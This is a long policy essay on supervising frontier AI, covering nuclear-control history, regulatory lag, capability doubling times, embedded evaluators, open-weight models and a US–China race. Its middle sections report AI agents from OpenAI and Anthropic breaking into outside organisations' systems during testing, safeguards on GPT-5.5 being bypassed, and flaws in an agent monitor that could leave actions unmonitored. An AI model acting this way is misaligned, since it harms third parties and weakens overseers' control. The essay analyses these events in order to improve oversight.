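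The bargain between the government and the nuclear industry has lasted since 1954, even though the industry almost stopped building reactors for much of that time. Utilities could wait for new reactors because they could burn coal or gas instead. A government that believed it was in an AI race would be much less patient with supervision that nearly halted AI development.

### The attempt at international control

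Domestic licensing could not stop other countries from building bombs. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the committee thought inspections alone would not work. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the agreement collapsed.

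The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. It returned mining to private companies, threatened violators with swift punishment and removed the great powers' veto on atomic matters. It also required a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first destroy their bombs, within three months, and that the great powers keep their veto. In December, ten delegates voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

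Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and many American officials thought theirs was too useful to give up. More fundamentally, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets.

Countries later accepted a weaker arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which promise to work towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, accept IAEA inspections (known as safeguards) and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop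 more countries from getting the bomb.

Safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured plutonium should be close to zero, but measurements are never exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurement error is 1%, the records could be off by 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and frequent stock checks. Inspectors can still miss a secret plant, as they did in Iraq before 1991. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

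Belfield wants to apply the same logic to advanced chips. His Secure Chips Agreement would register each chip, track it from owner to owner and send auditors to check a random sample. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. He points out that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, while each item on the list of nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has six to 59 manufacturers.

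### Thompson, Patel and the private bomb

The nuclear comparison became part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War within days of the company's refusal to change its terms. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, argued that the government's reaction was predictable. His argument has four premises:

1. Nuclear weapons limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already had them.
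2. Frontier AI is on course to become equally important. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
3. A state will not tolerate an independent power on its territory that could rival its armed forces.
4. A company that sets its own terms for how the military may use such AI is building that kind of power.

Thompson concludes that unless the company accepts the government's authority over how its models are used, the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. He concedes that models are not yet powerful enough to rival the military.

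Others found the third premise convincing. The economist Noah Smith defends it in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, arguing that a state can't enforce its laws against a private force it can't defeat. Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, imagines that a private company owns the first atomic bombs in 1945. The company offers them to President Truman only with a switch that disarms them over cities, and keeps unrestricted bombs for itself. Few readers would expect Truman to accept these terms.

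Patel agrees that no government would let the only maker of nuclear weapons decide how they are used, but he argues that AI is different. A bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy and also produced chemical weapons and bombers. Free societies restricted those weapons without taking control of every factory. He adds that the government can buy AI elsewhere, so one company cannot block it by refusing. He would accept Thompson's conclusion if a single company could build overwhelming military AI and had an insurmountable lead.

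His account of the history is a little too reassuring. During the Second World War, the American government stopped civilian car production and told manufacturers what to make instead. Free societies have directed whole industries when they thought their survival depended on it, though they let the factories return to ordinary business afterwards.

Patel is right that the government had other suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the military on the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. But officials still tried to punish Anthropic for refusing.

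Nuclear history offers less support for Thompson than he suggests. The companies that made the bombs worked as government contractors from the start. No American company ever controlled a bomb independently, so the government never had to decide whether to destroy such a company. With the 1954 Act, the government showed that it would let private owners have much of a powerful technology, provided the state kept the weapons. This history supports state control over military uses of AI, but not necessarily over the companies that develop it.

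### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The 1954 settlement worked because civilian and military uses needed different material and mostly different plants. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a set of well-defined techniques that use specific materials found in only some parts of the world. By contrast, the same AI model can correct a spreadsheet and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. Only software safeguards restrict the public version of Mythos to civilian work, and users may get around them. This overlap between civilian and military uses strengthens Thompson's case, because a government can't simply keep the military part for itself. It also weakens Patel's proposal to ban destructive uses, since officials would have to detect them among billions of ordinary requests.

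Nuclear accounting detects theft by finding that material is missing, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. This doesn't work for a trained model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte. It would fit on an ordinary hard drive and take a little over two hours to send over a fast office connection. Officials can count the chips used to train a model, as Belfield proposes, but running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips.

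Large training sites are at least as easy to find as reactors because they can use as much electricity as a city. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' queries. Inspectors would need access to the company's records to find out. If the company's home state regards the company's methods as military secrets, inspectors would face the same problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

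Reactor licensing also suits products that change little over decades. A four-year review is tolerable for a plant that will run for 40 years or more, but it would be far too slow for a model that leads its rivals for seven weeks. An AI regulator would therefore have to license the company and its methods, inspect continuously and examine individual models quickly.

These differences matter less to Patel's concession, which depends on how far ahead one company is. Governments may misjudge that lead. In September 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up with the American bomb within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, still insisted in 1948 that Soviet industry was too backward to come close. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American one. Officials who made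 a similar error about AI might seize a company because they thought its lead was unbeatable, when its competitors were only months behind.

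## When AI improves faster than supervisors can act

To stop a dangerous AI project, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Each step takes time, during which AI keeps improving. Regulatory lag in electricity mostly moved money between customers and investors, but in frontier AI it may mean that a rule written for one model takes effect when the company is already using a much more capable one.

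### Where the time goes

Officials learn about most AI accidents from the companies, which can't report an accident until they notice it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Detailed reports from OpenAI and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research followed on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

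Anthropic took longer to disclose a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest breach was in April, but Anthropic didn't disclose the breaches until 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would shorten only part of such delays, because a company can't report an incident before discovering it.

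Understanding a problem can take months, even with the company's help. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their view of what might slow progress changed several times as they received more data.

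Better AI also makes some measurements harder. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI helps programmers by comparing work done with and without it. The study paid $50 an hour, but a growing share of programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

The next step, deciding, is slow because governments usually have to consult, hold hearings and give reasons. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The FCC, for example, took six years to decide on MCI's first application, and licensing the Vogtle reactors took four.

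Enforcement is quick if the company cooperates, since it can stop a training run at once. If the company goes to court, the delay can exceed all the others. Anthropic and the Department of War were still in court more than eight months after Anthropic sued.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says this horizon doubles roughly every four months. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. METR's figures showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster since 2024.

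If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows during a delay of t months by a factor of

2^(t/T).

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year approval process. A developer that applied with a model capable of two-hour tasks could have one capable of 16-hour tasks by the time it received permission. The table compares shorter waits and other doubling times. The two-month column is hypothetical.

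| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| One year | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

These factors are rough. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Mythos was above that level. The measured task length also depends on how often the model must succeed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A supervisor deciding whether to trust a model would care about the 80% figure, while one worried about hackers would care about the 50% figure, because hackers can try again after a failure. Danger also doesn't necessarily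 increase in proportion to task length.

### Using a model before selling it

Many rules apply when a company offers a model to the public, but a developer can benefit from the model as soon as training ends. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Employees using the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. They had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

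These estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and they don't mean that Anthropic's research moves 12 times as fast. Suppose programming takes 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast. Work that took 100 hours would then take 45, with 5 hours of programming and 40 hours of everything else, so it would go about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

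Recursive self-improvement would further shorten the time supervisors have to act, because each model would help produce the next one sooner. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* attributes about half of AI progress over five years to better software, meaning everything except computing power. It suggests that AI able to do all AI research might make software progress ten times faster. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as fast. A four-month doubling time would shrink to about 22 days, so a 90-day wait would span about four doublings.

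The presentation also lists obstacles that could prevent this: new ideas may become harder to find, experiments need a lot of computing power, and developers have to train each new model from scratch. It concludes that none of them is decisive. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic says that the industry is "not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

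Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does the work while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude might lead most of the company's research by mid-2027.

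AI can lead more of the research without making it faster. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes unreleased Anthropic models. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though they think other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025.

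Other evidence suggests a much smaller acceleration. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data. When METR includes other developers' models, the estimate falls to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that public models alone could be consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. Epoch AI's index of public models has climbed at a steady rate since September 2024. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat.

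The amount of code is weaker evidence in either direction. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

METR's finding is the best evidence of acceleration because its staff saw the unreleased models' results. It supports a real speed-up at one company, probably with a large contribution from AI, but it doesn't establish that the speed-up will reinforce itself. METR's researchers saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop further progress within 12 months, but they aren't confident that there is none.

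### Powers to halt a project

If a law already let an agency stop a training run immediately, the agency wouldn't have to wait for new legislation, and the hearing could take place after the halt. The European Commission already has such a power over sales in Europe. In the United States, testers can usually only advise. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a similar gap in Britain. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI released it anyway.

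A power to halt depends on someone noticing the danger. Using it on weak evidence could also do a lot of damage, so officials may hesitate. A halt that expires after two or three weeks unless the agency justifies an extension would limit the damage from a mistake and give the agency a deadline for understanding the problem.

### Rules tied to measured capability

A rule can also settle the decision in advance, so that stricter safeguards apply automatically when a measurement passes a limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, contains such a limit for AI research, but that limit proved difficult to apply in 2026.

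Cotra (2026) explains the two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up below two in the public version of its risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

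In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the limit. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it already had. They may disagree about the limit's wording as well as the speed of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether that counts depends on how strictly one reads the second condition.

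METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the limit. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is almost long enough for a full doubling by Anthropic's own figure.

A limit works better if the rule says what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have triggered a rule that applied whenever the upper end exceeded two, but not one that required the lower end to exceed two. The first rule would cause more false alarms, but it would give developers a reason to produce better measurements.

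Any such rule can only be as good as the tests behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem worsens when testers move from single models to groups of agents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

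Embedded evaluators can see unreleased models and internal records, so they can shorten the first two steps. Early results on what they can find are encouraging. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

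Anthropic's experience with METR was similarly useful. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a small, coarse staff survey. In November, METR said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Without access to private data, outsiders would have had little basis for correcting the August report.

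The public often hears much later than the company. The table uses dates from METR and CNA.

| Review | Period covered or work completed | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 March 2026 | 19 May | 64 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | 11 August 2026 | 22 October | 72 days |
| AI research at Anthropic | 29 October 2026 | 5 November | 7 days |

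The first date, from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, is the end of the period under review, so the evaluators may have kept working after it. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring system during the pilot, so the public learned in October about the system as it was in July. A government that received findings directly would not have to wait for publication.

Publication causes most of the conflict. Anthropic removed from the November report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the removal because the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the removal leaves readers unable to check METR's conclusion. In the OpenAI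 pilot, the evaluators couldn't even say what the company had removed.

The companies have since negotiated over these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Both companies disputed that description. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms let OpenAI remove confidential evidence but do not let it remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. He still finds the access narrower than Altman promised.

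Evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic chose and pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. The ties create a clear risk of capture, though nobody has yet shown that they have changed a finding.

So far, embedded evaluators have found real problems but have had no power to make a company act. Anthropic announced new precautions on 30 November, less than four weeks after METR's report. The report may have encouraged these precautions, but Anthropic adopted them voluntarily.

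### Waiting periods

Those precautions included Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen it. A wait gives evaluators time to test a model before it helps develop its successor, even if no official has noticed anything wrong.

It slows research less than its length suggests, because staff carry on with the previous model. If a new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs the developer

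W × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. A 90-day wait costs 15 days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and 45 days if it would make it twice as fast. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cost about two days and seven days respectively. The brake is therefore weak when models improve gradually and strongest when one model is a large advance on the last, which is when supervisors most need time.

Fourteen days is too short for most of the reviews so far. The OpenAI pilot took three weeks and METR's work at Anthropic took eleven. Even 90 days would leave little time to act on an eleven-week study. A longer wait would help only if evaluators could start during training, and someone would have to check the company's logs to make sure it wasn't using the model early.

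Anthropic also postponed the main training stage of its next model from November to January. It says the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the number or said how many issues were serious, but the example suggests that a company can use a delay to improve security.

### AI tools for supervisors

Supervisors could use AI to read logs, run tests and look for patterns across thousands of records. METR already does some of this. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. Kwa had Claude check the mathematics in his study of coding, but no second person checked it.

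AI tools could help regulators understand a problem much faster, and the tools would improve along with the models under review. But a regulator that used Anthropic's models to check Anthropic's models would depend on the company for access, and the models doing the checking might have the same faults as the models being checked. Using models from several developers would reduce both risks. A developer's newest internal model might still be more capable than anything the regulator could use, unless the law gave officials access to it. AI tools would also do little to speed up hearings or appeals, even if they could read a year's logs overnight.

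## Pressure from outside: open models, new entrants and rival states

Even a regulator that acts in time can control only the companies within its reach. Outsiders can copy what those companies do, possibly with help from foreign governments. The rules could then prevent little, even if the licensed companies kept obeying them.

### How closely open models follow

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 is based on a generous test. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations of the scores. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

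*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. AISI also set the models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would be harder.

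The gap may have stopped shrinking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

A model some months behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

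Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Users can remove its safeguards and run it on private machines that no official can monitor. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Many licensing proposals use the number of operations in a training run to decide which runs need approval. Better methods and data reduce the computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need

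C / rᵗ

operations after t years. Suppose C is 10²⁶ and r is 3. After two years the capability needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the original amount. A regulator that licensed only runs above 10²⁶ would have approved the first company to reach that capability but might never hear of the next one.

Cheaper chips make entry easier still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $130 million training run to about $8.5 million in two years.

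The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023. Two other estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are close to it, but some newer estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025. It found 16- to 60-fold gains per year, depending on the averaging method.

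Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, now guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Writing for Epoch AI, he notes that published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. All these figures are uncertain because companies seldom disclose how much computing they use, and some tune their models to the tests. The table shows how much depends on them.

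| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until the capability needs only 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

### Why supervising the leaders may still be enough

New dangers usually appear first in the most capable models. If a company finds that its model can break into banks, a lag of several months gives the banks time to prepare before anyone can download a similar model. Supervisors can make sure that the leading companies give this warning and don't release the model early. The Firefox attacks suggest that this time is easy to waste, since they worked on flaws that developers had already fixed but that remained in users' browsers.

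Better methods also help the leaders. A company with a hundred times as many chips as a newcomer keeps that advantage when both adopt the same method, and it may gain more from the method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, it estimated that efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or 35% a year. It extrapolated the gains in large runs from small experiments, so the difference between large and small runs is uncertain.

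Followers often catch up by training on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the teacher's training computation. Rules that slow the leaders will also slow a follower that relies on distillation, because it needs a stronger model to train on, but they won't slow a company that makes its own discoveries.

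The chip supply gives regulators another hold over newcomers. Anyone who wants to train a very large model needs chips from a handful of designers and factories, and a government can make those suppliers report their customers. This is much less effective against someone who only wants to run a model that is already public.

A regulator can also lower its threshold. To keep up with threefold annual gains, it would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ operations to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. An agency could do this more easily than a legislature. But each cut would bring more companies under regulation, making it harder to carry out Belfield's plan to concentrate on five to ten large firms. Companies left outside the rules would avoid the cost of compliance, which could help them undercut the licensed companies, much as MCI undercut AT&T.

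American thresholds don't apply to models trained in China. Xi Jinping has urged other countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of large developing economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Chinese government can already stop a public AI service at home, but it has little reason to stop exports of open models that improve its relations with other countries.

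### The race as a game between two states

Even a government that could shut out every newcomer at home might relax its rules for fear of a foreign rival. A simple game shows why. Countries A and B each choose strict or loose supervision, and loose supervision lets a country's companies move faster. The table scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
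|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is loose | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A scores higher by loosening its rules whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if B is loose. B reasons the same way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both loosen and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had stayed strict.

The game assumes that strict supervision slows a country down. But some rules help it compete, such as security requirements that stop a rival from stealing its models. A government has reason to keep such rules whatever its rival does.

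Verification changes the incentives for the others. Suppose A has a probability q of noticing that B has loosened its rules in time to do the same. If B cheats, it scores 2 when A notices and 4 when A doesn't, for an average of 4 − 2q. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so B does worse by cheating when q is above one-half. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, provided they catch enough of them early.

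Fear of losing control of AI can also change the game if both governments share it. Suppose they believe that one country racing ahead creates a danger that costs each of them 1.5 points, and that a second country joining the race adds another 0.5. Their scores are now:

- 3 each if both are strict
- 2.5 for a country that loosens alone, and −0.5 for the strict one
- 0 each if both are loose

A now prefers to be strict if B is strict, but still prefers to be loose if B is loose. On these numbers, A will choose strict rules if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same, so reassurance matters a great deal. If scientists persuade only A of the danger, they will achieve little, because B will loosen its rules anyway and A will do better to follow.

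### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain a race between states even without an agreement. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if the rival seems close to sole control of superintelligence, because the rival might use the system to dominate that state or might lose control of it. The attacker could corrupt a training run, hack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it safer, they suggest that governments agree which actions would provoke which responses and build data centres away from cities.

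In the first game, suppose sabotage leaves a detected cheater with 0 instead of 2. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) on average, which makes it worse than complying once q exceeds one-quarter. With the threat of sabotage, much weaker inspection is enough to deter cheating, provided the potential cheater believes the threat.

That belief may be hard to sustain. A government that discovers cheating can always join the race and score 2. If it expects an attack to start a war with a nuclear power, it will probably prefer to race, and its rival will know that.

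The attacker also needs to know when to act. Even from inside Anthropic, METR's researchers couldn't determine whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. A foreign spy service would have far less information, and if progress is gradual, there may never be an obvious moment to act. The attacker might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, especially if the crucial advance were in software.

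Sabotage may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Similarly, an AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places and continue research while engineers repair a data centre. But Stuxnet also did serious damage without starting a war. Governments could use such covert attacks repeatedly, and a company might hesitate to risk hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment.

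The threat of sabotage would also put pressure on domestic supervision. If foreign powers regard data centres as military targets, the home government has a reason to guard them, classify what goes on inside and decide who works there. Even if fear of sabotage led a country to loosen its safety rules less, its government could still end up taking over the companies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

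President Trump argues that restrictions would endanger America's lead. He said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran reported.

This concern has some support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for a worldwide halt but estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a good reason not to halt indefinitely without China, but a much weaker objection to inspections or a delay of a few weeks, which would use up only part of the lead.

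In September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

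Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could help prevent them. Without it, if runaway AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government.

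Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

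These announcements suggest that both governments see some shared danger, which matters in the second game. But none of them limits what either country may train or lets one inspect the other. They make accidents less likely to start a conflict and do little to stop either side from loosening its rules.

### Two plans for joint supervision

A much more ambitious idea is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It assumes that the United States makes only wise decisions while other countries follow their own interests. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would jointly supervise AI while existing companies went on training and selling models. A ceiling would limit the models' capabilities, and the two governments would raise it together. China might accept because it is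 behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would have less reason to accept, unless it feared losing control of AI more than it valued its lead.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose something stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The coalition could change both limits later.

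| | *Plan A* | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Allowed up to a ceiling that rises over time | No training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Finding existing chips | Sales records, and the size and power use of data centres | Sales and power records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice |
| Checking their use | Monitoring equipment and foreign auditors in licensed data centres | Monitoring of chips in approved sites |
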